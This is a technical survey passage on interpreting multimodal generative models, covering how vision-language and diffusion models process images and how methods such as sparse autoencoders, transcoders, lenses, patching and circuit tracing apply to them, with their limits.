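# Interpreting Large Multimodal Generative Models: Cost, Evaluation and Robustness

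## What is being interpreted, and with which methods?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its designers choose the operations, but training sets the constants in them (the weights, often billions of them), so nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. Interpretability researchers record the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes for a given input, and look for structure in them that a person can understand and, ideally, use to predict or change the output.

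The best-known interpretation methods were developed for image classifiers, which assign an image one label from a fixed list, and for language models, which continue a text. Multimodal generative models handle more than one kind of data (text, images, audio, video) and produce open-ended content. Most attempts to interpret them focus on vision-language models, which take in images and text and write text, and diffusion models, which make images.

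### From pixels to words

A vision-language model usually has an image encoder, a projection and a language model, connected in that order. Gemma 3 4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, is a convenient running example because it is small enough to study in detail. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), the model first resizes a picture to 896 by 896 pixels. Its encoder, SigLIP, is a 417-million-parameter network that was trained to match pictures to captions. It divides the picture into a 64-by-64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each of the 4,096 patches.

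*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains the next step most clearly. Averaging over neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16. A linear projection (a single matrix multiplication) then converts each of the 256 remaining vectors to 2,560 numbers, the width the language model uses. These converted vectors are the visual tokens. Each one corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, but only loosely, because the encoder has already mixed in information from the rest of the picture.

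The language model then processes the visual tokens in the same sequence as the word tokens of the prompt. It has 34 layers, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position instead of replacing it. Kitano, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vocabulary*, write this as

$$H^{(\ell+1)} = H^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell+1)}(H^{(\ell)})$$

where $H^{(\ell)}$ holds the vectors after layer $\ell$. The running total is called the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention moves information between positions, and a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector at the last position into a score for every entry in the vocabulary. The model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats.

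One picture therefore leaves 256 × 34 × 2,560, or about 22 million, numbers in the residual stream before the model generates the first word of its answer. The number of visual tokens varies between models. Kitano and colleagues count 576 per image in LLaVA-1.5-7B and an average of 265 in Qwen3-VL-8B, where the number depends on the picture. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes successors to Gemma 3 that allow up to 1,120 visual tokens per image, some of which also have an audio encoder.

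### From noise to pixels

A diffusion model learns to undo damage. During training, the developers take an image $z$ (usually in compressed form), draw random noise $\epsilon$ and mix the two. In the version that Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, write out, the mixture is

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon$$

so that $t=0$ is the clean image and $t=1$ is pure noise. The network $f$ receives the mixture, the value of $t$ and a representation $c$ of the text prompt. Training minimises $\|f(z_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - z)\|^2$, which means that the network learns to estimate the direction from image to noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates that direction, takes a small step the opposite way and repeats, often dozens of times.

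In a text-to-image diffusion model, a text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. In many designs, cross-attention layers then let every region of the developing image draw on the vector of every word. The model runs the same weights on different inputs at each denoising step, so "the activation at layer 10" has no single value unless the step is also specified.

Some recent models both understand and generate images. Among those that Braun and colleagues study, Show-o2 and HunyuanImage-3.0 process text and images in one shared transformer, while BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 keep separate blocks for generating images and connect them through attention. Liquid and Janus-Pro generate an image one token at a time, like text, instead of by denoising. Many of these models are only partly unified. *What Generation Knows* (2026) points out that many use one image encoder for understanding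 and another for generation, because recognising a scene requires its meaning, while redrawing it requires fine detail.

### Maps, probes, lenses and patches

An attribution map scores each pixel, image region or word by how much it contributed to an output. Researchers can get the scores by covering part of the input and measuring how the output changes, by computing gradients (how much the output would shift for a tiny change in each pixel), or by using the attention weights. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) make a heat map for each of the 256 visual tokens from Gemma 3's encoder. They take the most narrowly focused parts of the last attention layers, average them within each layer and multiply the results together. They report that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region. Even a good map shows only where the relevant pixels are, not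 what the model computed from them.

Probes and lenses are used to study what information activations contain. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether there is a dog in the picture, from the activations alone. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A lens translates an activation into something readable. The logit lens feeds a vector from a middle layer directly into the model's final word-scoring step and lists the highest-scoring words. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear correction for each layer, because vectors in different layers can have different formats.

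Words describe some visual features poorly, however. Kitano and colleagues applied independent component analysis, a statistical method that looks for directions that vary independently of one another, to the visual tokens of 740 photographs. In Qwen3-VL-8B they found directions for broccoli and zebras, but also for the lower right of the image, which no single word expresses. Braun and colleagues used pictures instead of words. They inserted a hidden vector into a request for a drawing and let the model's own image generator draw it. When asked which continent the biggest land animal lives on, the models answered "Africa" without mentioning elephants, but the vector at the word "animal" produced a picture of an elephant. In a small set of such questions (at most sixteen per model), the drawings showed the unnamed object at least two thirds of the time, while text-based lenses ranked it among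 their ten most likely words in at most four questions per model.

Activation patching tests whether particular activations cause changes in a model's output. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies chosen activations from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to a text-only model, using sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives someone a snack. Changing Bob to Vanessa in the second input shows which activations carry the recipient's name. Steering is a related method in which the researcher pushes an activation in a chosen direction and observes the effect on the output.

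### Features, superposition and sparse autoencoders

Patching and steering both require choosing which units to change. Neurons, the individual numbers in a layer, are the simplest choice, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* based on two ideas. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space, so an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. Superposition means that there are more of these directions than the space has dimensions.

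A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, which could let a network store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When every feature was usually active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so each active feature also registers weakly as its neighbours. The network can tolerate that interference because two features are rarely active at once. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks, and the linear representation hypothesis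 itself has critics.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover the directions. It is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a frozen model. With $x$ for an activation, the usual form is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|z\|_1$$

The first line encodes the activation as a much longer list $z$, with one entry per feature, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The second line decodes $z$, rebuilding the activation by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each of which is one feature's direction. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on the total size of the entries in $z$, which drives most of them to zero. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a common variant that drops the penalty and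 keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

Sparsity favors one concept per feature when concepts usually appear separately. Suppose that "cat" and "car" are perpendicular directions of length one. If a dictionary has an entry for each, the penalty for representing a lone cat is 1. If its entries are instead the mixtures "cat plus car" and "cat minus car", scaled to length one, representing the cat takes both entries and the penalty is about 1.41. But when a cat and a car appear together, the penalty is 2 with the separate entries and about 1.41 with the single mixed entry. So two concepts that nearly always occur together may well end up as one feature.

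Cunningham and colleagues found that, in small text-only models, SAE features scored as more interpretable than neurons or the output of older decomposition methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers. The case against neurons may also have been overstated, since *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

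### Circuits, and explanations in words

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how a layer turns its input into its output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) proposed the transcoder to capture that step. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it receives the input of an MLP block and learns to reproduce the block's *output*. Replacing every MLP with its transcoder lets researchers trace features from layer to layer.

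Yang and colleagues did this for Gemma 3 4B, using transcoders with 163,840 features per layer, of which 48 are active at a time. For a given prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their current values. The influence of one feature on a later one is then the activation of the first times the strength of the connection, and the influences arriving at a feature add up to its input. Separate error nodes hold whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. Experts then group related features by hand into a circuit, a small diagram of the steps behind one behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that features combining visual and semantic content appear only from about layer 20.

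Another language model often names the features. Cunningham and colleagues used a procedure from earlier work at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 reads passages on which a feature is active and writes a description. GPT-4 then uses the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The description "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and the description of a feature for the letter W scored 0.55. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that a single-sentence description yields vague generalisations when a neuron responds to several distinct patterns. Newer methods train a model to answer questions about activations directly. The method that takes the least work is to ask a vision-language model why it gave its answer.

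### What makes an explanation good

That last option shows why the field separates faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. If a bank clerk turns down a loan because of the applicant's postcode, a letter that gives the postcode as the reason is faithful. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. A letter that cites low savings may satisfy the applicant and still be false. Similarly, a heat map centred on a dog's face may look convincing but be unfaithful if the model took the word "dog" from the prompt.

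Ground truth is the correct explanation, known independently of the method being tested. For example, an instructor who removes a fuse from a car and asks a trainee mechanic to find the fault already knows the correct answer. Researchers almost never have ground truth for large models.

A robust explanation should stay the same under changes that don't affect the model's computation, and it should change when the computation does. An explanation that is the same for every computation meets the first requirement but is useless.

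### The gap, and what "scaling" means

Interpretability research has covered multimodal models much less than text models. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) notes that most mechanistic studies concern language-only models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* reviews the use of probing, patching, the logit lens, SAEs and automated explanation on models that process images. The basic methods transfer with little modification, but getting insight from them takes more tailoring. At the start of 2025, there was no common benchmark for interpreting multimodal models, and the available software mostly displayed attention.

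Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* that progress with SAEs has yet to carry over well to vision, mainly because visual concepts are difficult and ambiguous to name. They trained the projection of a vision-language model so that its visual tokens would fit an SAE that already had text labels. This tripled the rate at which the most active labels matched the image, but it meant changing the model they were trying to explain. Models that both read and make images were still largely unexplored in early 2025. That has begun to change with the drawings of Braun and colleagues and with *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026).

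"Scaling" interpretability to such models can mean handling larger models, more modalities, longer outputs or larger feature dictionaries, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others. From Gemma 3 4B to the 27B version, the language model grows about eightfold while the image encoder stays the same. More modalities bring content such as sound, for which a heat map or a word list may be the wrong format. Longer outputs contain more to explain, since a classifier makes one decision while a paragraph-long answer contains a separate prediction for every token. Dictionaries also grow with the models. The transcoders for Gemma 3 4B already contain about 5.6 million features (163,840 for each of 34 layers), far too many for any team to read by hand.

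## What goes wrong when methods built for text models are applied to models that see?

To name a feature in a text model, researchers usually list the passages that activate it most and highlight the words where it is active. If those words are "Monday", "Friday" and "Tuesday", the feature probably stands for days of the week. According to Yang and colleagues, one word and its surrounding context are often enough to name a feature.

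This procedure breaks down when a feature is active on a visual token. The researcher can highlight the square of the picture that matches the token's position, say the 137th of 256, but that square may show a bare wall while the feature represents a dog across the room.

### Tokens without words

A word token starts as a row of the model's embedding table, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry, so researchers always know which word belongs to a position. A visual token comes from the encoder and the projection, and its vector need not resemble any row. The logit lens still turns it into words, but these are often unhelpful. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens from the part of an image showing a plate produced uninformative words in the early layers, and "plate", "white" and "round" appeared only from the middle layers on.

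Visual tokens can seem uninterpretable partly because of what the lens compares them with. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) ran about three million image captions through each language model and stored the vectors of words in context, at several layers. It then found the stored vectors closest to each visual token. Across 15 vision-language models, GPT-5 judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable by this method, compared with 32% using the embedding table and 24% using the logit lens.

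So visual tokens are more readable than the older lenses suggested. The 68% figure is generous, though, because a token counts as interpretable if any of its five closest words fits the picture, even if that word describes something outside the token's own square. Krojer and colleagues also did not study whether the matched meanings affect what the model writes. Their experiments use still images, but they suggest extending the method to speech, where researchers have already tried the embedding-table comparison.

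Some visual content, such as a particular position in the image, has no good word to describe it. Kitano and colleagues found that directions for such positions become much more common in the deeper layers of Qwen3-VL-8B but stay comparatively rare in Gemma 3 4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### Information that moves

Highlighting a square assumes that information stays where its pixels were. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* by copying the encoder's activations for the squares containing data points from one scatter plot into another. At the encoder's first layer, the swap changed the answer every time in all three models. In deeper layers, these squares mattered less and less relative to the layer as a whole, because the information had spread across the image. One of the three models, LLaVA-OneVision,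 has a SigLIP encoder, as Gemma 3 does.

How far information spreads seems to depend on how the encoder was trained. Kravets and colleagues tested the models whose projections they had retrained to fit a text SAE. They took highly active features whose labels named an object in the photograph and checked whether the most active visual token lay inside that object's bounding box. With Gemma 2 2B as the language model, it did so 93% of the time for DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, but only 20% of the time for CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. They suggest that matching captions favours a summary of the whole picture over local detail. They did not test SigLIP, which also learned from captions. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) describes an extreme form of the problem, in which patches of plain background carry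 information about the class of the whole image.

The tokens that most affect an output can also lie far from the relevant object. In *Where To Look?*, Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) corrupted an image, restored one activation at a time and measured how much of the original match between image and text each restoration recovered. In CLIP, the correlation between a token's effect and its overlap with the target object was 0.062 over 100 samples. In larger vision-language models, it ranged from about −0.02 to 0.09.

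The overlap measure may exaggerate the mismatch. It takes the area shared by the square and the object's bounding box and divides it by the total area they cover, so a small square wholly inside a large box still scores close to zero. But several of the most influential tokens had no overlap with the box.

### Attention in both directions, and too many features

In most text models, a word's vector can depend on earlier words but not later ones, which limits what could have activated a feature. Gemma 3 removes this restriction within an image, so each visual token can draw on all 255 others. A path from one square of the image to the answer may therefore pass through any other square. A question placed after the image doesn't complicate the tracing further, because visual tokens can't attend to later text.

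Yang and colleagues also often found many near-duplicate visual features active at once. They suspect that some features span several layers, which a separate transcoder for each layer cannot capture. Images are also an inefficient source of examples, since all 256 tokens of a simple picture may provide no more information about a feature than a single word would.

### Tracing a circuit through Gemma 3

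Yang and colleagues' February 2026 study of Gemma 3 4B is the most complete attempt to trace circuits despite these obstacles. They trained the transcoders on a mixture of plain text, captioned images and questions about images. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoders gave them a "replacement model" on which they could also run experiments.

For a given prompt, they calculate the influence of a source feature $s$ on a later target $t$ as

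$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\,J_{s\to t}\,f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and the vector $f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)}$ is what the source adds to the residual stream. The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ describes how the layers in between carry that vector to the target's position, and $f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}$ is the direction the target responds to. If the source has an activation of 4 and the weight is 0.5, the source adds 2 to the target's input.

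Freezing the attention patterns makes these contributions add up exactly, but it also means that the graph shows what travelled along the attention links without explaining why the model attended to those positions.

A large contribution from an error node, $e(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$, means that part of the computation is unexplained. After pruning weak nodes and links, Yang and colleagues usually have fewer than 2,000 features left to name.

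For features active on visual tokens, Yang and colleagues collect the pictures that activate each feature most and consult heat maps of them made by attention rollout. Each attention head in the encoder produces a table of how much each position draws on every other position. Yang and colleagues average the tables of the most focused heads in each layer, add the identity matrix because each position also keeps its own vector, and rescale each row to sum to one. They then multiply the resulting tables of successive layers.

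Multiplying the shares along a route gives one square's contribution to another across layers. Suppose one square draws 30% of its total from a second square, which drew 50% from a third in the layer before. The third square then contributes 15% to the first by that route. Adding up all the routes gives a heat map for each visual token.

However, rollout uses only attention weights. It leaves out what the heads copied from each position and what the encoder's MLPs did with that information, so a region can be bright on the map without having supplied anything relevant to the feature. Yang and colleagues partly compensate with better examples. Adding thirty pictures of sea otters made the features in their sea otter circuit much easier to interpret.

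The experts group the features by hand, then add up the influences between groups to get the links of the circuit. The process is slow and takes a lot of compute. Computing the activations for one graph of about 1,000 features took 20 GPU-hours.

### Otters, fingers and planets

The sea otter picture strongly activated a feature for sea lions, which look similar. It also activated a feature for animals with "sea" in their names, such as sea urchins and sea slugs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the language model keeps a partly separate space for visual similarity.

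Their claim that visual and semantic content combine only from about layer 20 may not hold for simple content, as they concede. When they showed the model an unfinished sum, features for numerals appeared in the lower layers. Krojer and colleagues found that in other models, visual tokens entering the language model already resemble contextual word vectors from its middle layers. The layer 20 figure may therefore reflect this model and its transcoders more than any general rule.

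The sum also showed a limit of the method. For an image of "1+2", the middle layers contained a visual feature for "3", but Yang and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether such features take part in the calculation or only represent its result.

In another case, the model answered "5" for the number of fingers on a six-fingered hand. Yang and colleagues traced a path from the image to the answer through a visual feature that combined a hand with the number five. In the main text, they write that the visual features for "6" were suppressed to the level of unrelated numbers, but in the appendix they report finding no feature for six or for six objects in the graph.

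They lean towards blaming the encoder for failing to represent the sixth finger properly, but a feature for it could also be missing from the graph because the transcoders never learned it or because the pruning removed it. A probe trained to count fingers from the encoder's output would help separate these explanations.

In one experiment, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet". When they suppressed the visual Mars features in the middle layers and switched on the Earth features they had found by tracing a picture of Earth, the later features and the answer changed to Earth. The picture of Mars also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although it contained neither.

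### How far the Gemma 3 results reach

The planet swap shows that the chosen features can control the answer in the replacement model. Yang and colleagues ran all their interventions on that model, so the result doesn't directly show that the original Gemma 3 would respond the same way. They also judged the outcomes by inspection rather than measuring a success rate over many images. A more convincing test would repeat the swap for many pairs of objects and compare it with equally strong changes to randomly chosen features.

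Interventions can mislead even when researchers run them on the original model. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) identified two routes from image to answer. The final position can draw on the visual tokens directly, or the information can first pass through the words of the question. When the researchers blocked the usual route, the models in some cases fell back on the route through the question. A model's behavior after an intervention may therefore not show how it normally works.

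Another limit is that Yang and colleagues studied only one model. Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, but used the same model, Gemma 3 4B. They used transcoders and SAEs to rank image patches by their contribution to a word, then removed the top ten. In their examples, removing the patches the transcoders picked lowered the word's probability more than removing those the SAEs picked. As a control, they paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photographs, and removing the top patches had almost no effect. This control is fairly weak, because removing *any* ten patches should leave such an answer unchanged. They also used their graphs to predict hallucinations, with modest success.

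Other models may well work differently. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* examines cases where a picture contradicts a statement in the prompt. LLaVA-v1.6 gave the answer that matched the picture only 9.2% of the time, and its answer formed in the middle layers. Qwen2.5-VL did so 80.7% of the time, with a sharp switch in the late layers. Researchers have also begun to apply circuit tracing to image generators. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts transcoders to the diffusion model FLUX.1.

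### The same task in words and in pictures

Circuit tracing in one model suggests that visual and verbal processing stay separate until late in the network. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) tested this separation more systematically in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, using three models: Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B. They built five tasks, each with matching text and image versions. In the counting task, for example, the model counts the bananas in either a list of words or a picture of the same objects. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of objects in a scene, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

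Their circuits consist of attention heads and MLP neurons, so the results don't depend on a learned dictionary. For each task and format, they estimated how much each component affected the answer and kept the smallest set with a faithfulness above 80%. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct answer that remains when all the other components have their activations replaced with those from a different prompt. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the components and the image circuits 15%.

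They measured overlap by dividing the number of shared components by the number in either circuit (the IoU, or intersection over union), and corrected for chance:

$$\mathrm{NIoU} = \frac{\mathrm{IoU} - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}{1 - \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 0% means no more overlap than between random circuits of the same sizes, and 100% means identical circuits. Overlap was close to 0% at the positions holding the picture or the list, 12% at the words of the question, and 38% at the last position, where the model produces the answer. Overall, it was about 18%.

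Different components can still do the same job. To check whether they do, Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the text and image circuits. Swapping the question-processing parts reduced faithfulness only slightly, as did swapping the answer-producing parts. Swapping the parts that process the picture or the list reduced faithfulness to the level of random components. The model therefore treats the two formats differently mainly when processing the content, and much less when handling the question or producing the answer.

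Nikankin and colleagues also found that visual tokens come to resemble the matching words only in later layers, after most of their information has moved to other positions. To test whether this delay hurts performance, they copied visual activations from late layers back into early ones and ran the remaining layers. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, which closed about 32% of the gap to the text versions. They searched over pairs of layers and kept the best, so selection may account for some of the gain. A similar procedure on the text prompts produced smaller gains than on the image prompts in about 79% of cases, which suggests that selection doesn't account for the whole improvement.

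A difference in method may explain why the resemblance appears late even though Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens are readable from the start. Nikankin and colleagues compared pictures and words at the *same* layer, whereas Krojer and colleagues allowed matches from any layer. If visual tokens enter the network already looking like words from its middle layers, they will match poorly with words in the early layers and better later.

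### Features that fire on both

Researchers can also look for shared concepts by training a single SAE on visual and word tokens together and seeing which features are active on both. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) show in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* that being active on both is poor evidence of shared meaning. They trained SAEs at four layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and had other AI models describe what activated each feature in pictures and in text. With a standard SAE, 66% to 77% of the describable features were active on both, but only 29% to 33% of those had matching descriptions.

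In one strange mismatch, a feature from the improved SAE described next responded to pugs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text.

Liao and colleagues tried to improve the dictionary by using the structure of images. They grouped neighbouring patches with similar attention patterns into regions and added two penalties to the SAE's training. One of them encourages each region to use few features. The other discourages a feature from being active in several regions of the same image:

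$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{es}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Bigl(\sum_{g=1}^{G} |s_j^g|\Bigr)^2$$

where $s_j^g$ is the strength of feature $j$ in region $g$. Because of the square, a feature with strength 1 in three regions costs nine times as much as a feature with strength 1 in one region.

The proportion of features with matching descriptions rose at every layer, by between 1.1 and 4.3 percentage points. But fewer features were active on both pictures and text. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all describable features that are active on both with matching meanings:

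| Layer | Active on both: standard → structured | Of those, matching: standard → structured | Active on both and matching: standard → structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

At three of the four layers, then, the structured SAE has a smaller share of features with the same meaning in both formats. Liao and colleagues report that its features fit coherent image regions better, with the overlap score at layer 15 rising from 0.516 to 0.594. They measured overlap with regions from the same grouping procedure they used in training, so some improvement was to be expected.

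### Making images fit a text dictionary

Kravets and colleagues avoided training a new dictionary by fitting the projection to a text SAE that already had labels. They did so by adding a reconstruction penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M}\bigl\|\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e_v^\ell) - e_v^\ell\bigr\|_2^2$$

The first term is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong words. In the second, $e_v^\ell$ is a visual token at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the set of layers where the constraint applies (the first five). The encoder and the language model stay fixed.

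The constraint made it possible to edit single objects. In 100 photographs, Kravets and colleagues changed only the visual tokens covering a chosen object, subtracting the text SAE's direction for that object or adding the direction for another. An AI judge gave 2 points if the model's description changed as intended without false additions, 1 if it changed but with invented details, and 0 if the edit failed. With DINOv2 and Gemma 2 2B, removing an object scored 1.43 on average and replacing it scored 1.46, compared with 0.22 and 0.06 when they trained the projection without the constraint.

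The scores don't show some odd results. After a cat was removed from a picture of a couch, the model described a person sitting there. With CLIP as the encoder, the averages were only 0.40 and 0.18, which we would expect if information about an object is often found outside the squares that show it.

These experiments show that a projection can learn to express images in the terms of a text dictionary, but not that ordinary vision-language models do so. Without the constraint, visual tokens in the Gemma 2 models fitted the text SAE only in the final layers, and in LLaMA 3.1 8B they never did. Yet Krojer and colleagues judged most visual tokens readable in models built on the closely related LLaMA 3 8B. Tokens that fit a text dictionary poorly may therefore still have content that words can describe.

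## How do you explain a model that makes images step by step?

The circuits that researchers have traced in vision-language models all end in an answer, such as "5" or "Earth". The model computes a score for that answer, so researchers can ask how much each feature raised or lowered the score. They can do the same with a classifier's score for a label. A diffusion model has no such score, because its output is a whole picture and no single number in it represents a fact such as "the stop sign is white".

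Researchers get around this in two ways. Some explain one of the network's internal features instead of the picture. Each circuit in *DifFRACT*, for example, leads to one feature at one layer, position and denoising step. Others change something inside the network and use a second model to judge how the picture changed.

The model also uses the prompt many times while making an image. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) studied SDXL Turbo, a fast version of the image generator Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) that needs only one to four steps. Eleven of its blocks use the words of the prompt at every step. To explain how a word affected the picture, researchers therefore have to say when it had its effect as well as where.

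### Two runs at every step

Many image generators run the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerate the difference. The technique is known as classifier-free guidance. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, give the rule as

$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

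where $\epsilon_c$ is the network's estimate of the noise with the prompt, $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is its estimate without the prompt, and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. They use $w = 7.5$.

The effect of steering therefore depends on which run is steered. Suppose that adding a feature shifts either run's estimate by the same small amount $\delta$. Adding the feature to both runs moves the guided estimate by only $\delta$, because the shifts cancel inside the brackets. Adding it only to the run with the prompt moves the guided estimate by $w\delta$, or $7.5\delta$. Adding it to that run and subtracting it from the other moves the guided estimate by $(2w-1)\delta$, or $14\delta$. Surkov and colleagues use this last method for SDXL because they found that adding a feature to both runs made its effects inhibit each other.

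When a model uses guidance, researchers also tend to leave one of the runs unexplained. Yeung and colleagues, for example, record activations only from the run with the prompt. SDXL Turbo and FLUX.1 schnell, the main model in *DifFRACT*, avoid this problem because they work without guidance. That makes them convenient to study but less typical.

### What a feature does depends on the step

Early and late steps affect different aspects of the image. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained SAEs on a popular text-to-image model and found that the locations of active concepts predicted the final layout surprisingly well even before the first step was complete. Interventions could change the layout in the early steps, the style in the middle steps, and only minor details of texture in the final steps.

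The circuits in FLUX.1 schnell, which makes an image in four steps, show a similar shift. For 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature, *DifFRACT* measures how much of the influence in each circuit comes from the text side of the network. The share averages 89.9% at the first step and 5.4% at the last. In a related model, SD3.5-medium, the shift goes only about halfway.

In one experiment, the researchers strongly suppressed the text features for "cat" in either the first two steps or the last two, and annotators compared the pictures without knowing which was which. Early suppression removed the cat from 72.2% of 36 pictures, while late suppression at the same strength removed it from none. A researcher who named these features from their most active words would call them "cat" at every step, but they determine whether a cat appears only in the first half of the process.

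The location of a concept in the network can also change. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) found that activity related to a concept moves from an early block of SDXL to middle and later blocks as the noise disappears.

Some evidence suggests that features are stable across steps. Surkov and colleagues trained SAEs only on SDXL Turbo's one-step process, but the SAEs also reconstructed activations well throughout the four-step process and in the original SDXL with 20 steps. The set of active features also overlapped strongly from one step to the next. But comparing only neighbouring steps can hide a slow drift. A vector that turned by ten degrees at every step would always have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its predecessor, yet after nine steps it would be at right angles to its original direction. A feature can also stay active after it has stopped affecting the image, as the cat features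 show.

### Dictionaries for a process

Surkov and colleagues were the first to train SAEs on a text-to-image diffusion model. They chose the four blocks with the largest effect on the picture and trained a separate SAE on what each block adds to its input. Pictures for 1.5 million captions provided 384 million vectors per block. Their best SAEs have 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time. Features in one block mostly affected composition, while those in two others affected details and style.

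This design leaves researchers with several dictionaries and no way to tell whether a feature in one corresponds to a feature in another. Lei and Yao instead trained one dictionary of 10,240 features for the same four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL, with small adjustments for the block and the step. This dictionary left 40.0% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 49.2% for separate SAEs. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because they tested the separate SAEs on one-step generation without guidance.

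Yeung and colleagues went further and made each feature describe a course over time. They took Stable Diffusion 1.5, recorded activations at six of its 50 steps, and joined the six vectors for each position in the picture into one long vector. An SAE trained directly on these vectors spends much of its capacity on repetition, because most of what is present at one step was already there at the step before. So they first fitted a linear prediction of each activation from the previous one and kept only the error:

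$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Suppose part of a picture becomes grass between the second and third recorded steps and stays grass. The grass appears in the raw activations at the third step and every later one, but in the errors $r_i$ it appears mainly once, when the change happens. The SAE receives the first activation followed by the five errors, and the researchers can convert any feature back into a sequence of ordinary activations.

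They trained this SAE on 50,000 generated images, with 3,840 features, and compared it with one trained on the raw sequences. In the new SAE, 64% of the features had at least 60% of their effect at a single transition between steps, compared with 4% in the other. The new SAE was worse at reconstructing the activations (it explained 47% of their variance instead of 58%) but better at reconstructing the changes (31% instead of 18%). Comparing the two only on how well they reconstruct activations would have favoured the SAE whose features are less informative about timing.

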